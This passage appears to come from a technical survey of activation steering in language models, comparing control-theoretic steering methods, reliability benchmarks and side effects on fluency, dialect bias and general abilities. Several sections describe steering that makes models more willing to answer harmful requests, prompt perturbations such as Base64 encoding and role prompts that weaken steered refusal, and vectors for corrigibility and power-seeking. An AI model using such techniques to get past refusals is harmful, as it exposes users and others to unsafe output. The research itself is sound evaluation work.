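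### How linear are the layers?

Transformer layers are not linear, but Skifstad and colleagues need only an approximation. Around a reference activation $\bar z$, a layer $\phi$ satisfies

$$\phi(\bar z + \delta) = \phi(\bar z) + A\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where the remainder shrinks with the square of $\delta$. Every smooth function has this property close enough to $\bar z$. The stronger claim in the paper is that a layer's Jacobian is similar for very different texts, which would allow one set of gains to serve every prompt. If the Jacobian were exactly the same everywhere, the layer would be a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

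To test this, they computed 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2 2B and compared the directions in which each produces its largest outputs. A similarity score of 1 means the dominant directions and their strengths match. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers, well above the level for random matrices, but lower in the middle layers. For prompts about one topic, the score in the middle layers was about 0.5. The pattern was similar in other models, and some similarity remained between groups as different as code and Japanese text.

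The weak spot is inconvenient because researchers often find that middle layers are the best place to steer. The score also compares only the output directions. Two layers that write along the same direction could score 1 even if one responds to the first coordinate of its input and the other to the second. A single matrix would then predict at least one of them badly. And if activations sit in basins separated by barriers, as Finlayson and colleagues found, the Jacobian must vary a great deal along a path from one basin to another. High similarity among activations from real text is weak evidence about the region between them, which a strong push might have to cross.

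The paper also derives a bound on how far the activations can stray from a reference path $\bar z_k$. Let $\delta_k$ be the deviation at layer $k$, and let $\Phi_{k,i}$ be the product of the matrices $A - K$ from layer $i$ to layer $k-1$, which describes how a deviation changes on the way. Then

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\Big(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \frac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)$$

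The constant $L_i$ limits how sharply the layer curves, and $\varepsilon_i$ arises because a layer doesn't map one average activation exactly onto the next. The bound is useful only if the controlled layers shrink deviations. If each layer halves the deviation and adds an error of 0.1, the errors contribute at most 0.2 on top of the effect of the starting deviation. If each layer enlarges the deviation by 10%, the same errors can contribute as much as 5.7 after 20 layers.

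In tests with ten runs per model, the deviations stayed below the bound. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_i$ from the largest curvature in sampled runs, so the curvature for an unusual prompt could exceed their estimate. With adversarial prompts, and with Japanese input steered toward a path for code, the bound became looser but tracking remained stable.

The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference path. The formula for $u_k$ responds only to the part along $v_k$, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the controller that steers the text. Even if it did, it would limit the strength of a feature inside the model, and would constrain the generated text no more than LiSeCo's guarantee does.

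### Activation-LQR against the other controllers

To find out how much planning adds, Skifstad and colleagues built a second controller, Setpoint-PID. It measures the same gap at every layer during generation but uses the PID formula, with no model of later layers. They tested both, along with earlier methods, on five runs of 1,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic text. These are the percentages of toxic continuations:

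| Model | Unsteered | PID Steering | ODESteer | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR | Reduction by Activation-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 110-fold |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 23-fold |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 28-fold |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 43-fold |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 30-fold |
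| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 27-fold |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72 | – | – | 0.28 | 0.22 | 17-fold |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64 | – | – | 2.32 | 1.12 | 5-fold |

The ratios are imprecise because so few toxic texts remain. For Llama 3 8B, a rate of 0.12% is 6 texts out of 5,000, and one more would lower the reduction from 43-fold to 37-fold. The 110-fold reduction depends on 2 texts. The much smaller reduction on the 70-billion-parameter model is less likely to be due to chance, since that model still produced about 56 toxic texts. It may reflect limited tuning or a real difficulty with larger models.

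The reductions came with some loss of fluency. Perplexity rose from 8.95 to 12.26 on Gemma 2 2B and from 8.96 to 22.35 on Qwen 2.5 3B, which the paper can't explain. On the models with 8 billion parameters or more, it rose by at most 24%. Setpoint-PID sometimes raised perplexity much more, to 192 on Llama 3.2 1B and 376 on Qwen 2.5 3B.

Measuring the activation during generation gives less consistent gains than the theory might suggest. Setpoint-PID was far better than PID Steering on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, about equal on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and worse on Qwen 2.5 3B. PID Steering also did not repeat its earlier advantage over a plain mean shift, which left 0.50% of texts toxic on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.86% for PID Steering. The two were almost equal on Llama 3 8B. The comparison did not include LiSeCo.

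Activation-LQR's advantage over Setpoint-PID appears mainly at demanding targets. On a set of highly toxic prompts with $\lambda = 1$, Setpoint-PID reduced toxic output from Llama 3 8B from 39.7% to 2.7%, while Activation-LQR reduced it to 13.2%. At $\lambda = 2$, Setpoint-PID reached 0.3%, but its distinct-2 score fell from 0.69 to 0.19, a sign of heavy repetition. Activation-LQR reached 3.7% with a distinct-2 score of 0.58.

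However, the same $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily mean an equally strong push, so it's fairer to compare settings with similar toxicity. Setpoint-PID had 2.7% toxicity and a distinct-2 of 0.54, while Activation-LQR's neighbouring settings had 3.7% with 0.58 and 1.3% with 0.55. This is a small advantage for Activation-LQR's planning, but the same comparison on Gemma 2 2B slightly favours Setpoint-PID.

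With vectors from the original prompts, Activation-LQR also reduced toxic continuations of a separate set of internet comments, from 7.18% to 0.24% on Llama 3 8B. The same procedure can steer toward two concepts at once by tracking a separate gap for each. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the share of stories about football went from 14% to 90% and the share about churches from 2% to 62%, so the same $\lambda$ can have very different effects on different concepts.

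On TruthfulQA, the combined score rose substantially. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without steering and with Activation-LQR:

| Model | Unsteered | ODESteer | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.2 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 | 63.5 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
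| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.6 | 60.0 | 52.1 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 53.2 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.3 | – | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 |

The largest gain, on Qwen 2.5 32B, came with a 7.4-point drop on MMLU. Steering toward truthful answers would ideally leave general knowledge unchanged, so the controller was also changing something else. On Qwen 2.5 14B, ODESteer achieved about four-fifths of Activation-LQR's gain and lost less than a point on MMLU.

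The absolute scores may also be too favourable, because the truthfulness vectors came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which asks the same questions as the open-ended version used for testing. This matters less for comparing the methods, since they all used the same contrasting examples. The paper also reports identical truthfulness results for PID Steering on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, including the standard deviations, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

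### Speed and memory

Activation-LQR generated 33.9 tokens per second on Llama 3 8B, compared with 47.3 without steering, 40.6 with ODESteer and 47.6 with a plain added vector. Skifstad and colleagues store the full matrix $K_k$ for every layer, which takes 2.0 GB of memory on top of the 9.6 GB for the model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, computing the Jacobians beforehand takes about 28 GB on top of 41 GB for the model.

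The formula doesn't require most of this overhead during generation. To steer toward one concept, the program could store the single vector $K_k v_k$ for each layer, then measure the gap and add a multiple of that vector. This would take about as little memory as ordinary steering vectors.

Calculating the gains still takes a lot of computation. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reduces it by projecting activations into a much smaller space and solving the Riccati recursion there. A video diffusion model runs through its layers again at every denoising step, so the method treats each pair of layer and denoising step as one time step. It computes the gains around one representative run and reuses them for new prompts.

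## How reliably steering works

A steering method that moves the average output in the right direction can still fail other tests of reliability. It may move the outputs for many individual inputs the wrong way, lose its effect when someone rewords the prompt, or have a weaker effect than simply asking the model for what you want. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* adds that researchers mostly test each new method on datasets made for it, which makes methods hard to compare.

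### Effects on individual inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 sets of two-option questions. Each set covers one trait, such as corrigibility, sycophancy or a preference for quick rewards. They built the vector from 40% of the questions in a set, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the other half. Their measure is the gap between two logits,

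$$m = \ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the trait and $y^-$ is the other answer. They steered the model at seven strengths from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ and fitted a straight line to the gaps. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, is the change in $m$ for each unit of strength.

Suppose three questions all start with a gap of $-1$, and steering at a strength of 1 moves the gaps to 1, 1 and $-2$. The slopes are 2, 2 and $-1$, with a positive average of 1. But the probability of the desired answer rises from 27% to 73% on the first two questions and falls from 27% to 12% on the third.

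On real datasets, Tan and colleagues found that some inputs moved the wrong way for every trait, and almost half did for several traits. A vector unrelated to the trait would be expected to move about half the inputs each way, so the vectors for those several traits gave almost no control over individual answers. Many traits also had a typical slope near zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that the data may have been too poor, that the model may not represent the trait along a line, or that what people call one trait may be several separate things inside the model.

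Some of the variation between inputs came from the answer format. Although the training questions balanced the two letters, the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was "B", and a self-awareness vector worked better when the desired answer was "A". This bias affects how far steering moves the answer, so correcting the model's initial probabilities for its ordinary preference for one letter doesn't remove it. The format explained much of the variation for some traits, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

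The study tested two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and traits that were easy to steer in one tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). How easy a trait is to steer therefore seems to depend mainly on the trait, or on the questions used to test it, and less on the model.

### Predicting which traits will respond

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. He used 36 question sets of the same kinds, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. He steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 with a strength of 1 and compared $m$ with and without steering for each input.

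Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the trait. This share counts any decrease in $m$, even one too small to change the answer, so it measures how consistent the direction of the effect is, not how often steering does harm.

Two properties of the training activations predicted success. One is how closely the activation differences from individual questions align with their mean, the steering vector. Suppose two questions give differences of (3, 1) and (3, $-1$). Their mean, (3, 0), points in almost the same direction as both, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). Differences of (1, 3) and (1, $-3$) are just as long, but they mostly cancel when averaged. Their mean, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to each.

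Steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way for traits whose differences had a higher average cosine similarity to the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the traits that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a trait had the same length, the average cosine similarity would be the inverse of that ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest traits and less than 0.25 for the hardest. Even a good steering vector is therefore a rough summary of the examples used to compute it.

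Part of the link with effect size arises because Braun adds each vector at its natural length, so the push is weaker when the differences cancel. A weaker push doesn't explain why more inputs move the wrong way, but cancellation can if some of the differences point in opposite directions. For example, if two-thirds of the inputs need a push of $+3$ along some direction and one-third need $-3$, the mean is $+1$, which moves the last third away from the trait.

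The other predictor is separation. Braun projects the activations onto the line through the two group means and computes

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group along that line. With means at $+1$ and $-1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4, and for bell-shaped groups only about 2% of each falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 1 and about 31% does. Higher separation went with larger effects and fewer wrong-way inputs.

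Braun also found directions that separated the two groups with little or no overlap even for traits that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he fitted the classifiers to the same 1,000 activations he then plotted. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 1,000 points, even with random labels.

Braun concludes that adding a fixed vector fails when no single direction captures the trait. The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions for easy and hard traits, so choosing a better strength for each input probably wouldn't solve the problem. Controllers such as LiSeCo, which adjust only how far an activation moves along one line, may therefore fail on the same traits. ODESteer also changes the direction, so it may work better, but Braun tested neither method.

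Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples of the trait, but no kind was clearly best. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering moved 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way. Vectors built for the same trait from different kinds of prompt often pointed in quite different directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

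Adding instructions or examples made the training differences agree more closely. With some of these prompts, a vector built from ten questions was almost the same as one built from hundreds. If agreement directly caused reliable steering, these vectors should have worked better. Perhaps the differences agreed partly because every question came with the same added text, and the vector captured that text as well as the trait. Low agreement may therefore be a useful warning sign for a given prompt format, even if increasing agreement doesn't itself make steering more reliable.

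Ye and colleagues, by contrast, steered much more effectively by taking activations from just before the behaviour appears. They tested free-text answers and searched for a good layer and strength, whereas Braun kept both fixed and tested every vector on the same multiple-choice format, which he acknowledges may favour vectors built from matching prompts. The two results are compatible if the source of the activations matters more when a model writes free text than when it chooses a letter.

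The predictors take little computation, even if they don't identify a cause. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses $d'$ to choose which layers to steer instead of searching over all of them.

### New prompts and fixed settings

People usually don't build a new steering vector for every prompt, so Tan and colleagues tested vectors on prompts that differed from those used to build them. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The effects were weaker on average, but traits that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

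Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the relationship was weak (rank correlations of $-0.26$ and $-0.46$ between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer). This pattern is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, imitate deployment more closely. They choose one strength for each method on separate calibration data and never adjust it again. Then they change the prompt by giving the model a role, rewording the template, translating the question or encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The table gives some of their results as the average probability of the target answer:

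| Behaviour, model and method | Unsteered | Steered | With role | New template | Base64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B, Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B, Inference-Time Intervention | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B, Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
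| Refusal, Llama 2 13B, Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Gemma 7B, Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Adding a role to the prompt removed more than half of the gain on hallucination for Llama 2 7B, but raised the refusal score. The unsteered column covers only the original prompts, so it's unclear how much of each change comes from the steering. For example, a prompt that makes the model more cautious could raise the refusal score without any steering.

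The same problem affects the most dramatic result, the collapse under Base64, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign that steering is brittle. Almost every score falls to about 0.5, which is what guessing between two answers would give. The models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters and may have been unable to decode the questions, in which case steering would have had no understood question to act on.

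Ding and colleagues then judge each combination of model and method on control, preservation of other abilities and robustness. On refusal, all eight combinations in their summary failed the control test, which requires a high enough score, a large enough improvement and consistent results. Only Contrastive Activation Addition on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test.

That pass is partly due to how robustness is calculated, which is the score under the worst perturbation divided by the score on clean prompts. Gemma fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and kept 83%, while Llama 2 7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and kept 66%. Gemma did better by this measure because its clean score was lower, even though its score under perturbation was also lower than Llama's. A method that never did better than guessing could keep 100%. A more informative measure would divide the gain over an unsteered model under the perturbation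 by the gain on clean prompts.

Other methods also work less reliably outside the conditions of their original tests. For instance, LiSeCo's language steering was much weaker on code. *Steering off Course* examines three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and finds that their effectiveness varies widely from model to model.

### Steering against a plain instruction

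The obvious alternative to steering is to prompt the model for the behaviour you want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts per setting, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from labels of sparse-autoencoder features, and a typical task is to answer an unrelated question while bringing in the concept. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the model has to explain how to make a cake while including references to programming constructs.

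For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which went before the user's request. The trained methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the user's request and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. Sun and colleagues later used the same score for HyperSteer.

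Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection column gives the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The steering scores are averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
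| Fine-tuning by small edits to activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning by small additions to weights (LoRA) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting with an instruction worked best overall, and its lead was bigger on the larger Gemma model. That model followed instructions much better than the smaller one, while steering vectors worked hardly any better on it. If the lead keeps growing with model size, prompting should have an even bigger advantage on the best current models, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend.

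The linear probe detected concepts as well as any method but was one of the worst at steering. The same problem could affect LiSeCo and other controllers that steer toward a probe's target.

Later methods have closed much of the gap between steering and prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains vectors on preferences between responses and reports a much smaller gap on four sizes of Gemma. On the larger Gemma 3 models, its vectors for suppressing a concept also withstood attacks in the prompt that overcame a written instruction. Resistance to such attacks is one of the better reasons to steer, because a user who can get the model to ignore an instruction still can't remove an added vector through the prompt.

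Sun and colleagues describe HyperSteer as performing on par with prompting, but this holds only for descriptions seen in training. On those, HyperSteer's best version roughly equalled prompting's scores of 0.73 on the smaller model and 1.08 on the larger. On unseen descriptions, HyperSteer scored 0.61 and 0.93, while prompting scored 0.76 and 1.09. Unseen descriptions are the fairer test because prompting needs no training for a new goal.

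Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what an instruction does inside the model. They ran the same response through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, unlike a fixed vector, which pushes every token equally. Their method learns a strength for each token from its activation $a$:

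$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot a + b)\, z$$

The steering direction is $z$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If $w \cdot a + b$ is $-0.5$ at one token and 1.2 at the next, the method leaves the first token's activation unchanged and adds $1.2\,\alpha z$ to the second's. The method is trained to reproduce either the activations or the responses that the instruction produces. Training only on responses in which the instruction worked can in principle make the method more effective than the instruction itself. It compared well with prompting on two of the three benchmarks tested, AxBench and persona steering.

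AxBench may also underrate sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues mostly used automatic labels to match features to concepts, and acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with supervision and came close to the score for LoRA fine-tuning. This weakens the case against the features themselves, but supervision requires examples of the target concept, and the main convenience of sparse autoencoders was that they didn't need any.

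AxBench covers a narrow kind of control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark's concepts as often too fine-grained, and notes that its test prompts are a general sample, not designed for each concept. Asking a model to mention programming constructs in a cake recipe is a fair test of whether a steering method can insert a topic, but a weaker test of whether steering can make a model more honest.

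### What the scores measure

Some methods appear more successful than they are because they are scored with the same tool that guided them. In the Mix and Match experiments, for example, the success rate was much higher according to the classifier in the energy function than according to an outside one. Using an outside classifier isn't always enough, since classifier scores and human ratings also differed in the PPLM experiments. AxBench has a subtler version of the problem because GPT-4o mini both wrote the training examples and judged the answers, which may favour methods that learned to imitate its writing.

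Language models can also misjudge text that steering has damaged. *Sweep Less, Steer More* warns that a judge may count nonsense as a successful case of hallucination, so the paper rates text quality separately. Choosing a minimum quality is difficult because the ranking of methods can depend on it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests several minimum scores for fluency and instruction-following on 50 AxBench concepts. With a minimum of 1.0 out of 2, every concept passed and no method lost more than a tenth of its advantage over the unsteered model. Above 1.2, the losses grew quickly, especially for the methods that steered most strongly, and at 1.7 no concept passed with all methods.

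Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but they may measure the wrong thing. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which "A" always meant taboo, "B" normal and "C" expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what each letter meant.

With the original letters, steering moved the score gap toward the target by 4.63 on average. Under the five other assignments, the gap between the original letters still moved by 3.00 to 4.13, while the gap between the intended meanings moved by between $-0.97$ and 2.18. In some cases, then, steering pushed the model away from the intended meaning. These results suggest that the vector mostly favoured a letter rather than a meaning. Gao and colleagues traced the effect to a component of the vector that acts on the choice between letters. This component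 has 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but using it alone preserved 96.3% of the effect.

This is an extreme case, because each letter had only one meaning when Gao and colleagues built the vector. Panickssery and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues, mixed the letters to prevent this. The result also varied by task, with the letter dominating overall in a test of logical inference and the meaning dominating in questions about everyday conduct. Still, a good multiple-choice score does not prove that a vector controls the behaviour it is named after. Gao and colleagues also used Llama 2 to generate 918 free-text responses, steered for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, and found that these could lead to different conclusions from the multiple-choice scores.

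Choosing the strength on the test questions also inflates results. Suppose 14 strengths work equally well, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest score will then be about 0.34 too high, which is more than the difference-in-means method's entire AxBench score. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the strength for each concept on five instructions and scoring it on five others. The choice is noisy with so few instructions, but the noise doesn't inflate the score.

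A good test also needs a comparison to show whether the direction matters, because a large enough push in any direction changes the output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares its vectors with others of the same length, with vectors built from shuffled labels, and with vectors that disturb unrelated output by the same amount. *SteerCheck* (2026) tests how much of an effect comes from the labelled direction when the total disturbance is fixed.

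Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Tan and colleagues used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Braun used one with 7 billion. The largest model had 9 billion in Wu and colleagues' study and 13 billion in Ding and colleagues'. Outside researchers can't add vectors to a model whose weights are secret, but its developer can. Wu and colleagues cite one study by a developer, Anthropic's 2024 test of steering features to reduce social bias, which found that stronger steering also harmed the model's other abilities.

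## What else steering changes

A steering method can reach its target and still have unintended effects. Some are closely related to the target, such as when text steered away from insults becomes repetitive. Others are only distantly related, such as when a steering vector meant to shorten answers also makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Detoxification and minority dialects

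Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which used PPLM and GeDi to make GPT-2 less toxic. Xu and colleagues measured the steered model's perplexity on tweets that people had written, whereas most studies measure perplexity on the text that the steered model writes. If perplexity rises, the model has become worse at predicting that kind of text, and probably at writing it.

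PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". To test dialect, the researchers compared tweets in African-American English with equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, so a difference in topic can't explain the results. Unsteered GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African-American English versions, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

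A ratio of 400 doesn't mean that the output is 400 times worse, but detoxification also lowered human ratings of quality more on African-American English prompts. Crowdworkers compared continuations from detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often on the African-American English prompts as on the others.

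Xu and colleagues found similar problems when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on harmless text or kept the least toxic of ten outputs, so the cause isn't specific to steering. They blame the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the identity words with toxicity. A difference-in-means vector could have the same bias if the toxic and harmless comments differ in dialect.

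*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) measured similar losses in models trained on data with toxic documents removed. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data predicted text about female and male actors equally well. With filtered data, its predictions were worse for both, but more so for text about women. They also worsened more on African-American English than on white-aligned English. Ratings of the generated text's grammar, comprehensibility and consistency changed by at most 4%, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem.

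Toxicity scores also became less informative. After strong detoxification, people judged most high-scoring outputs to be harmless. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

Perplexity can also miss severe bias. Suppose a filter accepts every kind of text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Welbl and colleagues prove that for a text of $n$ tokens, it can't raise the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by more than

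$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a filter discarded 99 of every 100 outputs about women. The model would then almost never write about women, but its per-token loss on a 100-token text about them would therefore rise by at most 0.046, which raises perplexity by less than 5%.

More recent work has tested whether steering can reduce dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested preferred standard American English continuations, even when the preceding text was in African-American English. Activation steering changed this preference more than prompting or LoRA fine-tuning did. These results don't show whether steering against toxicity still damages the dialect in current models. Perplexity figures for newer controllers such as Activation-LQR don't settle this either, because they are averages and would barely change if the loss were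 confined to one dialect.

### Fluency and general abilities

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word "specificity" for how well steering leaves everything except the target unchanged. They divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
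- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives unusual or adversarial prompts.

Five methods were tested on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One aim was to reduce needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a prop knife for a play. The other was to make models rely on information in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training.

Goyal and Daumé assessed general specificity by measuring accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as well as perplexity. They measured perplexity on answers to ordinary instructions because repeated refusals have a misleadingly low perplexity. When they steered to reduce needless refusals, they found a statistically significant loss in only one of 20 combinations of method and model. A vector trained by gradient descent raised Qwen 2.5 7B's perplexity from 3.8 to 16.0 and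 lowered its MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

However, a loss can be real without being statistically significant. Each test had 500 questions, and drops of up to 8 points on MMLU didn't count as significant. Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K even without steering, because it ignored the required answer format, so steering could not lower its score. (It did about as well with and without steering when the researchers graded it more leniently.)

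Measures can also disagree. When Goyal and Daumé used ReFT-r1 to make Qwen rely more on the prompt, its perplexity rose from 3.8 to 14.8, but its MMLU accuracy went up by a point. MMLU's multiple-choice questions need only a one-letter answer, so they can't measure damage to longer text. Diversity scores count repeated words, so they wouldn't show that a model keeps making the same point in different words.

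Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used Contrastive Activation Addition to make vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They steered models both toward and away from these traits and measured the effects on four ability tests. On Qwen 2.5 14B, every vector changed MMLU accuracy by less than a point. But steering away from the traits lowered scores by 3.7 to 9.5 points on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts without a list of options, while steering toward them raised scores by about a point. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering in either direction lowered GSM8K scores by 3 to 7 points. MMLU is the usual check, but relying on it alone would have missed most of the damage to Qwen. MMLU does reveal damage in some cases, such as when Activation-LQR lowered a larger Qwen model's score by 7.4 points.

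### Shifts in related behaviours

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) looked for side effects across 17 datasets, grouped into seven areas: harmfulness, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral or political judgement. Social behaviour includes sycophancy, favouring a particular brand, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in three of these areas, making the models less biased, less prone to hallucination or more willing to answer harmful requests, and each time measured the effects on the other areas. They compared five methods. One is Contrastive Activation Addition. Two others add directions found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Of the last two, one removes a direction from the activations and the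 other sets its strength to a reference level.

To summarise the side effects, they compute the typical size of the change over all datasets outside the target area, which they call entanglement:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$, and $N$ is the number of datasets. If steering raises one score by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves two unchanged, entanglement is about 7 points. Because improvements count as much as losses, entanglement is a sensible measure of unintended change but not of harm.

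Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. The largest average shift in any area was just over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Some changes were much larger than these averages, and one measure of social behaviour worsened by as much as 76%. Someone who tested only reasoning would have found almost no side effects.

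The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers left and Llama's right. Making models more willing to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic, but it made Llama and Qwen less likely to change the stance of an opinion when asked to rewrite it. The same steering greatly worsened Llama's explicit bias and moral judgement but barely changed Qwen's. In some cases, reducing implicit bias in Qwen made its explicit bias worse.

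Siu and colleagues also divide each method's effect on the target by its entanglement. The ratio is negative in nine of the 44 combinations they report. Entanglement can't be negative, so steering must have moved the target itself in the wrong direction in these cases, although the paper describes them as cases where the side effects outweigh the improvement. A high ratio can also be misleading, because one method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen even though its effect on bias was small.

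### Refusals under adversarial prompts

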